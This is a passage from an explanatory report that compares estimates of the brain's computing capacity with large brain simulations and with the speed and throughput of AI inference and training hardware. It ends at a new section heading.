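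### What the models leave out

Part of the progress in size comes from keeping the neurons simple, so a model's neuron count is a poor measure of its biological detail. The microcircuit, the Digital Brain and CerebroSim all treat a neuron as a single point, without branches that do their own processing. A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, used more detailed biophysical neurons. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s for it. The simulation ran 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 62 per node, whereas CerebroSim has 4.7 million simple neurons per node.

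The synapses are also simplified. Like CerebroSim, the Digital Brain takes only its large-scale wiring from scans and chooses individual connections at random. Golosio and colleagues say the Digital Brain doesn't store each synapse, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source and weight of every connection. The 14,012 GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than five bytes per synapse, so it is hard to see how full tables would fit.

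CerebroSim can recompute synapses instead of storing them. Whenever a neuron fires, the program runs a random-number generator from the same starting value, which recreates the same targets, weights and delays each time. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues don't say whether their largest run used this method. It only works for synapses that never change, because weights changed by learning have to be stored.

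Neither human-scale model includes learning. Feng and colleagues left it out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. Speed is also an obstacle, since learning and development take days or years. A simulated day takes about an hour for the microcircuit at 22.7 times biological speed, but 65 days for the Digital Brain at its best speed. At that rate, simulating ten years of childhood would take 650 years. Adding changeable synapses would increase the computation needed for both simulations.

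Making the Digital Brain more realistic would also require much more hardware. Its neurons average at most 1,000 inputs in any region, while some neurons in a real brain have about 10,000. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses need about nine times as much hardware, which would mean roughly 126,000 GPUs. Their model also has no synaptic delays. Compared with a time step a thousand times shorter, its one-millisecond step produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within one simulated second, and the errors grow in longer runs.

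Zanichelli and colleagues call simulations at this scale feasibility studies. Such simulations show that a computer can hold and update a network of roughly human size, but not that the network can think. Feng and colleagues, for instance, illustrate normal and epileptic activity with the spikes of 5,638 of the 86 billion neurons, and do not test the model on any task.

The Digital Brain came closer to a test of cognition. One of the authors looked at 30 pictures in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant each one was, and the researchers then used the model to predict his ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. To make each prediction, the researchers adjusted the input to the model's visual cortex until the activity there matched his scans, let the signals spread through the network, and converted the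 result into a score with a formula based on his real brain activity and ratings. The model therefore started from his brain's response to each picture instead of the picture itself, and did not have to identify what the picture showed.

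## Estimates of brain-equivalent compute and the units they use

Nobody has written a program that does everything a human brain does, so researchers estimate brain-equivalent compute indirectly. Most multiply the number of synapses in the brain by the number of events each synapse handles per second and the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs per event. With 10^14 synapses, one event per second and ten operations per event, this gives 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

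An estimate in FLOP/s measures total throughput, so very different machines can match it. A machine with 10^14 units that each do ten operations a second reaches 10^15 FLOP/s, and so does one with a million units that each do a billion. But a million operations that must run one after another would take about 28 hours on the first machine and a millisecond on the second.

The multiplication does not include the brain's serial speed. An average synapse receives one spike a second, but it acts within about a millisecond of a spike's arrival.

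### Moravec's retina

In the 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina rather than on a count of synapses, because engineers had already written programs that did some of the retina's work. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain has roughly 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions a second.

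This method requires no theory of what a synapse computes, but it assumes that the retina mostly detects edges and motion, and that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The estimate also depends heavily on the scaling rule. The retina has roughly 100 million neurons, counting its light-sensitive cells, so the brain has fewer than a thousand times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give about 10^12 instructions a second, a hundredth of Moravec's figure.

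### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap deals with copying a brain rather than matching its abilities. They listed levels of detail at which an emulation might work and estimated the computing capacity that each would need in real time. These are five of them:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 |
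| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude because nobody knows which details of the brain its abilities depend on. More measurements of neuron or synapse counts would hardly narrow this range.

Even at a single level of detail, how a program schedules its updates can change the total a thousandfold. Updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond takes 10^18 updates a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike a second, it makes 10^15 updates a second.

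Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a similar saving for neurons in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. A program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spikes in that period at once, instead of checking at every time step whether it fires. Loops in the brain limit how long the program can wait, since a neuron's output can come back and affect its own input, but that takes at least as long as a spike needs to travel.

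Christiano also warned against overcounting a brain's computation. An Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017, does about 10^14 FLOP/s, but simulating every transistor in it would take vastly more. He proposed that any method for measuring a brain should also give the right answer for a chip. This is a reason to distrust the bottom rows of the table as measures of what a brain can do, although they may still be accurate estimates of the compute needed for a molecule-by-molecule copy.

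### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance. The mechanistic method, which he trusts most, multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes each receives per second and the operations per spike. It gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The low end is based on 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike, and the high end on 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 operations per spike.

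The operations per event are the hardest of the three to estimate, because they depend on how much of a neuron's biology matters. Christiano favoured low numbers. He could not think of a task for which a detailed model of a neuron's ion channels would be a more useful building block than a simpler model. He also thought that simulating the randomness of neurotransmitter release would add little computation. Other experts disagreed with such low estimates, and dendrites that do their own processing would raise the number.

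Moravec's retina calculation uses the functional method, which takes the compute of an artificial system that does the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also considers the visual cortex. In a rough version of that comparison, one assumption changes the result a thousandfold. ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10^10 operations per image, or 10^11 a second for ten images. If 1% of the brain does this job, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s, but if sorting photographs is only a thousandth of what that tissue does, the figure is 10^16. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex estimate as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low. Some newer neural network models of the retina suggest higher numbers, and he gives them even less weight.

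The limit method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts to set an upper limit on its compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Twenty watts is therefore enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

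Christiano did not accept this as a proof, because a well-designed computer can in principle do very complex calculations while erasing almost no information. He derived a lower ceiling from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain uses at most 10^20 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, per second. Christiano said he would be extremely surprised if the brain got more computing out of one ATP molecule than engineers get out of one floating-point operation, so he was very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough.

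The fourth method works from the brain's communication. Carlsmith describes it only briefly and says he has not vetted its estimates.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He calls these subjective levels of confidence and says that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower numbers.

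Ten V100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100,000 at the prices Carlsmith gives. A real machine would fall short of that speed on work that resembles brain simulation. CerebroSim, for example, sustained about 1% of its hardware's peak. Carlsmith's estimates leave out this kind of loss and cover only running a system, not training it. Training ResNet-152 took about 10^19 operations, a billion times as many as classifying one image.

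### From messages to operations

Christiano argued that the brain's communication may be easier to measure than its computation. Suppose a neuron fires once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond. The spike can then come at any of 1,000 moments, so it carries about 10 bits. If the timing mattered to the nearest microsecond, the spike would carry only about 20 bits. An estimate of communication is therefore much less sensitive to unknown biology than a count of operations.

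About 100 million axons connect the brain's two halves. At 10 bits a second each, they carry a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, every second. With other long axons included, Christiano's likely bound on long-distance traffic is about one gigabyte a second, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. For short-distance traffic, in which each neuron can reach some 10 million neighbours, the bound is about 100 gigabytes a second. The V100 exceeds both bounds, exchanging about 1,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory and 300 with other chips.

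Converting a communication estimate to FLOP/s requires an argument about computer design. Christiano's best guess is that two computers similar in communication are also similar in computation, if we know nothing else about them. That would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

He supported the guess by assuming that a good designer, whether an engineer or evolution, splits resources about evenly between communication and computation. Halving the share for communication would increase computation by only 50%. However, the split has changed a lot over the history of computing. Ordinary processors do much less arithmetic per byte moved than graphics processors, so basing the same argument on an ordinary processor would give a far lower estimate for the brain.

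### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by communication alone, without converting it to arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a machine can follow the links (edges) between nodes in a very large network, which computer scientists call a graph.

The measure comes from Graph500, a benchmark for supercomputers. The machine builds a random graph, picks 64 starting nodes, and runs a breadth-first search from each one, visiting all the neighbours, then all the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until it runs out of new nodes. The search involves hardly any arithmetic. Most of the time goes to fetching data from scattered addresses and sending messages between processors, much as it does when simulating the delivery of spikes.

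Because a brain can't run the benchmark for traversed edges per second (TEPS), we estimate its score by treating its neurons as nodes and its synapses as edges. Each spike that crosses a synapse then traverses one edge, so the brain's TEPS equals its number of synapses times their average spike rate. AI Impacts used 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, which implies average rates between 0.1 and 2 spikes a second.

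AI Impacts described this estimate as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. It is independent of Moravec's estimate, but it shares two factors, synapse count and firing rate, with Carlsmith's mechanistic range, so an error in either factor would distort both estimates. Its advantage is that it doesn't require guessing the number of operations per event.

The calculation relies on several assumptions instead of that guess. It treats following a link as equivalent to a spike, which would be wrong if spikes carried much more information than the benchmark's messages. It also assumes that nearly all the important communication happens between neurons, not inside them. Finally, it uses the average firing rate of neurons as the average for synapses, so the true figure is higher if the neurons that fire most often have more synapses than the rest.

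The benchmark's nodes also have fewer links than neurons do. They average 32, while AI Impacts estimated 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron, counting inputs and outputs. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, because ten connected nodes with ten links each place nearly the same load on a machine as one node with 90. The benchmark's links are also random, which makes them harder to follow than the brain's mostly local ones.

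### The Graph500 record

When AI Impacts made its estimate, Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, held the record at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's estimated range. By June 2025, Japan's Fugaku led the list with about 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, according to RIKEN (2025), the institute that runs it.

In November 2025, NVIDIA took first place on the Graph500 list with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, using 8,192 H100 graphics processors in a data centre in Dallas. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Fugaku dropped to second. The November list was still the latest on the Graph500 site in mid-June 2026.

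The record is 23 times AI Impacts' lowest estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of its highest, which is 6.4 × 10^14 links followed per second. If communication is the main obstacle to matching a brain, a machine that exceeded the highest estimate would be good evidence that hardware had overcome that obstacle.

It would not show that the machine could run a brain model in real time. The Digital Brain delivered about 5 trillion synaptic events a second on 14,012 GPUs, roughly an eightieth of the TEPS that NVIDIA reached with fewer, newer GPUs. The older hardware explains part of that gap, but the tasks also differ in ways that favour the benchmark.

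Many Graph500 programs use a shortcut called direction optimisation. Once the program has reached most nodes, it checks each remaining node for a link to one it has already reached. As soon as it finds one, it skips the node's other links, but the score still includes them. A brain simulator can't take this shortcut, because every spike that reaches a neuron changes its voltage.

Timing is also easier in the benchmark than in a brain model. NVIDIA's graph had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion links, so at the reported speed a full search takes about 85 milliseconds. The search spreads in a few waves, some with trillions of links, so the program can pack many messages together. A brain model that runs in one-millisecond rounds has to synchronise 1,000 times a second, with about 100 billion synaptic events in each round if it has 10^14 synapses.

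The graph in Fugaku's run is closer to the brain in size. An earlier Graph500 table lists it with 2^43 nodes, or 8.8 trillion. At 16 links per node, it has about 140 trillion links, which is close to the number of synapses in the human neocortex. Fugaku could search all of them in about 0.7 seconds.

The price of communication has probably fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. It estimated that brain-level TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015 and guessed that this would fall below $100 in seven to fourteen years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, NVIDIA's cluster costs about $16,000 an hour, which puts the cost of the brain's range at $700 to $26,000 an hour. That is six to seven times cheaper than in 2015. At the rate AI Impacts assumed, a factor of ten every four years, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 400.

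### A budget in chips

The number of chips a brain model needs depends on which resource we count. Take a model with 10^14 synapses that stores each weight in 4 bytes and handles one event a second at each synapse. The weights fill 400 terabytes. Each event requires reading one weight, so the memory has to deliver 400 terabytes a second. For arithmetic, we can use Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. If each AI accelerator does 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, reads 8 terabytes a second and holds 192 gigabytes, the model needs one accelerator for the arithmetic, 50 for the memory bandwidth and about 2,100 to store the weights.

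| Resource | The model needs | One chip supplies | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Memory traffic | 400 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | 50 |
| Storage | 400 terabytes | 192 gigabytes | about 2,080 |

Storage determines how many chips the machine needs. Carlsmith's range for arithmetic spans a factor of 10,000, but the total is the same throughout that range, since even 10^17 FLOP/s takes only 50 chips. Arithmetic would become the limit only above about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is more than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons.

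Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Today's largest machines have enough memory for the smaller budget here, 400 terabytes of weights. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with more than 4,000 accelerators of 288 gigabytes each. Their combined memory is about 1.1 petabytes, nearly three times what the weights require.

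The budget's memory traffic is 4,000 times Christiano's estimate of 100 gigabytes a second for short-distance communication in the brain. Christiano counted each spike once, as a message from one neuron, while the budget includes a four-byte read at every synapse the spike reaches. The brain does not need these reads because it stores each weight in the synapse itself.

The 2,080 chips needed to store the model also provide 42 times the memory bandwidth it needs to run at biological speed. Each chip could therefore read its own weights 42 times as often, and the model would run 42 times faster than biology, if the spikes reached the right chips in time.

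How fast the network between chips lets a brain model run depends on where the program places the neurons. If each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second, they send 86 billion spikes per simulated second. If each message takes 8 bytes and an average neuron's targets lie on ten chips, each chip receives about 3.3 gigabytes of messages per simulated second. A network link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes a second, enough for about 15 times biological speed. If the targets were scattered at random, an average spike would have to reach about 900 chips. Each chip would then receive about 290 gigabytes per simulated second, and the same link would limit the model to about a sixth of biological speed.

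Scattered targets would also waste memory bandwidth. With about a thousand synapses per neuron spread over 2,080 chips, most chips that receive a spike need only one or two weights for it. If memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, reading a single four-byte weight uses eight times the budgeted bandwidth, which would cut the 42-fold surplus to about five. Keeping a neuron's targets together reduces both problems, but the cortex has too many long-distance connections for any placement to eliminate these problems.

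### Does a capable system need all those synapses?

This budget may be too high for an AI system that only has to match human performance, because such a system may not need to store 10^14 weights. A language model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fit on six of these chips. Much of the brain's wiring may compensate for slow or unreliable parts, as Byrnes suggested for the cerebellum, and a computer without those weaknesses could omit that wiring.

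Christiano expected that for a wide enough range of tasks, allowing a machine to work differently from the brain would do little to change the FLOP/s required. Open Philanthropy's notes give his example of a 1960s computer, many of whose programs, such as those for sorting lists, were probably close to the best possible. A newer machine that had to match the old one on every task and input therefore could not use much less computation. He expected the same of the brain because people can do so many things that for at least one of them, on some inputs, the brain probably uses a large part of its capacity on a method within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible.

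This is a good argument about matching the brain at everything, but a single demanding task is enough to make it hold. The tasks that employers pay for could all take much less compute. One of Christiano's own examples, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, illustrates this. Computer scientists think that no method does much better than trying every combination in the worst case, but they know methods that are enormously faster on many inputs.

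Christiano's argument is also about arithmetic, but the largest item in the budget is storage. A fast processor can recalculate some things that a slow brain has to store, so a system could need about as many operations as the brain but far fewer stored weights. The size of this reduction probably depends on how much of the brain's storage holds knowledge, which a computer would also have to store, and nobody has measured that amount.

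## Running AI systems: speed per answer against total output

A language model doesn't necessarily think a million times faster than a person, even though a graphics processor runs more than a billion clock cycles a second and a neuron fires at most about a thousand times. In mid-2026, a leading commercial model at its standard speed gave each user about 54 tokens a second, roughly five times as fast as people read. Its hardware serves many users at once, so the total output is far higher than what any one user receives.

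### Why a token takes millions of clock cycles

A language model has to run all its layers for each new token, and it can't start on the next token until it has produced the current one. Adding hardware can make each pass faster, but in ordinary text generation the passes still have to run one after another.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, works through the delays on Nvidia's A100 processor, which runs at 1.41 gigahertz. The chip needs about 30 cycles to reach its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to reach the next one. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. One that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model of the time had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to run in sequence, so a token took at least

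200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. Each token therefore takes some 28 million clock cycles.

The essay uses this figure to explain why nobody was serving models much faster, but 100 microseconds is the time for a multiplication that uses the chip efficiently. At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, 200 multiplications would take less than a millisecond. A provider willing to waste arithmetic capacity could therefore serve models faster, and by 2026 several were selling this faster service.

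One commenter on the essay thought a millionfold speedup over the brain was physically possible if every weight in the network had its own multiplier, as every connection in the brain has its own synapse. The commenter calculated that a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor, if built this way. The essay's author replied that a single circuit with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300 kilohertz. The commenter then proposed spreading the multipliers over about 10,000 chips with optical links.

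The commenter estimates that matching a human reaction at a million times the speed would mean evaluating 187 layers in 299 nanoseconds. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a 2026 machine built for low delay, takes 350 nanoseconds to send one message between chips, longer than the time allowed for the whole reaction.

### A lower bound on the time per token

Two delays matter most when a model generates text for one user. The chips have to read the weights from memory, and if several chips share a layer, they have to combine their partial results before the next step can begin. If these delays don't overlap,

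time per token ≥ active weights in bytes / memory bandwidth + layers × synchronisation delay per layer.

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The bandwidth is the total across all the chips.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a model of this kind for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. One of his examples is Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. At two bytes per weight, it fills 140 gigabytes, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second. In the simplest version of his model, each layer needs four synchronisations, and each synchronisation takes longer as more chips take part. His formula gives these times:

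| H100 processors | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 processors. Adding more slows it down, much as eight IPUs ran the cortical microcircuit more slowly than four. A better network layout would reduce the slowdown at 100 processors, but the delays would still grow with the number of processors.

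These speeds are optimistic because real synchronisation has a large fixed delay. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, mentions a standard communication method that takes 30 microseconds on an eight-processor machine even to combine a single byte. Without such delays, a provider could keep quadrupling its speed for every doubling of the cost per token by spreading the work over more chips.

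Erdil's fuller model includes these costs and suggests that newer hardware has raised throughput much more than serial speed. For Llama 3 70B with its weights compressed to one byte each, he calculates a maximum of 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Peak arithmetic speed rose about tenfold from the V100 to the H100, while the maximum speed of a single stream rose by less than 50%.

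Larger models are slower, but the slowdown is less than proportional to their size. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, since a larger model can usefully spread over more chips. He checks this against Google's best times for three sizes of its PaLM model, which were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Adding layers slows a model more than adding width, because each layer adds synchronisations that have to happen in order.

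### Sharing the weights among many users

A chip that reads 70 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one person leaves nearly all its arithmetic circuits idle. Batching uses more of these circuits by processing one token from each of many conversations in the same pass, so the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch.

Take the one-byte version of Llama 3 70B on a single H100, and ignore everything except weights and arithmetic:

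| Conversations in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 | 47 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 | 14,100 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 |

Up to about 300 conversations at once, memory access limits speed, so adding users doesn't slow the answers. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, so a larger batch slows every answer and adds almost nothing to total output.

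In practice each stream slows well before the batch reaches 300. When a model runs on many chips, the partial results they exchange grow in proportion to the batch. The chips also have to read each conversation's key-value cache, a record of its earlier tokens that users can't share. Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 36 gigabytes. With more than seven such conversations in a batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading the model's 244 gigabytes of weights.

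Providers therefore have to choose between fast streams and cheap ones. Erdil could match the speeds providers offer only by assuming that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it is generated. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, the Fast tier runs GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's top model in mid-2026, up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard tier. It costs twice the standard price, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets the extra speed, but smaller batches would be one way.

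Input is cheaper than output because the whole prompt is available from the start. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel and keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

A more expensive way to cut the delay is to store the weights in on-chip memory, beside the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of this memory. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras runs OpenAI's model this way for the Ultrafast tier. The weights stay on the wafers, and tokens move from wafer to wafer as they pass through the model's layers.

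OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times that of the standard tier. That implies about 54 tokens a second for standard service, close to the 50 in the 2024 example, although the model is far more capable. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on the launch, puts the other fast services for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at roughly 100 and 150 tokens a second, respectively.

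Smaller models run faster still. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a test of the Groq 3 LPX by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. The machine ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens a second with a context of 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours the LPX because it handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the public services shared their hardware among many customers. Nvidia also reported 10,996 tokens a second in its own demonstration of the same model.

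An LPX rack has 256 chips with a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second, so it could read all 31 gigabytes of weights (at one byte each) in less than a microsecond. Yet a token took about 290 microseconds in the independent test. Reading weights is therefore no longer the main limit for the rack as a whole. Most of the time probably goes to messages, arithmetic and waiting, since the layers still have to run in order.

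Running a model this fast uses hardware inefficiently. The model used less than 0.1% of the rack's peak arithmetic capacity, counting only the operations on its weights. Each chip holds only half a gigabyte, so the weights alone need about 62 chips, while one of Nvidia's newest graphics processors has room for nine copies of them. A model with a trillion weights would need thousands of LPX chips, and the independent test didn't cover models that large.

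Hardware makers have responded by dividing the job between two kinds of machine, giving the parallel work to the one with the most arithmetic capacity and the serial work to the one with the shortest delays. Cerebras and Nvidia have announced a system in which Nvidia's graphics processors read the prompt and Cerebras wafers generate the answer. Nvidia pairs its own processors with the LPX in the same way. Nvidia's own measurements of this second pairing show gains of roughly three to five times over the graphics processors alone on a model with two trillion weights.

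### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic circuits to speed up a single stream. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model can then check them all in one pass because the draft, like a prompt, is known in advance. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft, and the small model starts again from there. Erdil explains that this rule gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

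If the large model accepts each token with probability a, a draft of g tokens yields on average

(1 − a^g)/(1 − a) tokens per pass.

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, a round yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, a round takes the time of 1.5 large-model passes, so text appears about 2.2 times as fast. Longer drafts soon stop helping. Even an endless draft would yield only five tokens per pass, because the large model rejects one drafted token in five on average.

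Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for speculative decoding with pairs of Llama models. In his calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, the technique raises the speed of the most attractive service from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by 12%. It works because much of language is predictable, which is also why typists are faster on English than on random letters. The model still has to take the unpredictable steps one by one.

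Diffusion language models start with a rough version of a whole block of text and refine all its tokens together over several passes, instead of writing them in order. According to company figures in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, Mercury 2 generates 1,009 tokens a second on ordinary Nvidia hardware and completes a response in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both rivals are small, fast models, so these figures are only weak evidence of how diffusion would compare with the strongest systems.

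Inception's earlier Mercury Coder models reached 737 and 1,109 tokens a second on an H100. According to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, both scored lower than DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, a conventional model, on all six coding benchmarks, although they beat several other models on some of the benchmarks. Fewer passes also mean less depth. Liu and colleagues' theorem about diffusion suggests that this could matter on problems that need long chains of dependent steps, and speed tests wouldn't show the effect.

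### One long chain or many short ones

A model can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on several shorter attempts followed by a majority vote. The long chain did better in most of the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite. Other experiments from 2025 had more mixed results.

Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues tested models on deciding which points in a network are connected, a puzzle designed to be serial. They proved that for some networks, one long chain of reasoning can do what would otherwise take exponentially many short ones, and their experiments supported this. A short chain that stops halfway along a path gives almost no information about where the path ends, so voting among many such chains only combines guesses.

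Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra compared the two approaches on ordinary reasoning benchmarks, using five open models and equal numbers of tokens. In their serial version, the model saw its previous attempt and tried to improve on it. The serial version beat voting among independent attempts in about 96% of the combinations they tested.

Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues found the opposite when they lengthened reasoning chains by adding a prompt such as "Wait" each time a model was ready to answer. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model changed correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the same number of tokens was used for independent attempts followed by a vote.

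One possible explanation for these results is that extra depth helps only when the model has useful work left to do. A model tracing a path through a network has a next step to take, and one revising a flawed draft has errors to fix, but a model with a finished answer may have neither. None of the experiments measures how much depth a task requires, because a better way of combining parallel attempts could change the result.

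Parallel chains also finish sooner than a single chain with the same total number of tokens. At 54 tokens a second, a chain of 32,000 tokens takes about ten minutes, while eight chains of 4,000 tokens running in parallel take 74 seconds. The short chains also cost less to run, because they can share each reading of the weights and the model rereads far less of its own earlier text. Doubling a chain's length roughly quadruples the rereading, so the long chain needs about eight times as much as the eight short ones together. A fair test would fix the time or the cost, and either way the parallel chains would look somewhat better than they do at equal tokens.

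### Training: larger batches and the latency limit

Training is parallel in a different way. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the errors, adjusts all the weights and repeats. Thousands of processors can share one batch, but each adjustment has to wait for the previous one. Larger batches reduce the number of adjustments needed because averaging over more examples gives a more reliable estimate of the right change.

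The gain runs out once the average is reliable enough. In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described this with a *critical batch size*, which they estimated from how much the adjustments computed from individual examples vary. (It is unrelated to the 300 conversations at which a chip runs out of spare arithmetic.) If B is the batch size and K the critical size, reaching a given level of performance takes 1 + K/B times the minimum number of steps and 1 + B/K times the minimum amount of data.

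| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Training at ten times the critical batch size takes 5.5 times as much computation as training at the critical size, and cuts the number of steps by less than half. The critical size tends to grow during training because the model learns the easy patterns first, and the remaining ones are harder to distinguish from noise.

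The minimum number of steps and the time each step takes limit how large a training run can be if it has to finish by a certain date. If one step needs 1,000 synchronisations of 10 microseconds each, it takes 10 milliseconds, and about 780 million steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run processes 3 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule of thumb is to have one weight for every 20 tokens, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run needs about 3 × 10^30 operations. More processors would not raise this limit, but doubling the useful batch size would quadruple it, since both the data and the model could double.

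In 2024 Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph made a much more careful estimate for Epoch AI. They concluded that moving data would start to seriously reduce the efficiency of three-month training runs above about 2 × 10^28 operations, more than a hundred times the largest run at that time, and that latency would rule out runs above about 2 × 10^31. They noted that larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could push these limits much higher, so the estimate is a weak guide to what other ways of training could achieve.

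In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so training time also depends on how fast the model generates text. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes half an hour at 54 tokens a second. A thousand rounds of attempts, each waiting for the last, would take three weeks, no matter how many processors generated attempts in parallel. Developers can shorten this time by using faster hardware for generation, or by letting the model learn from slightly outdated attempts so that rounds can overlap.

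### Comparing models with people

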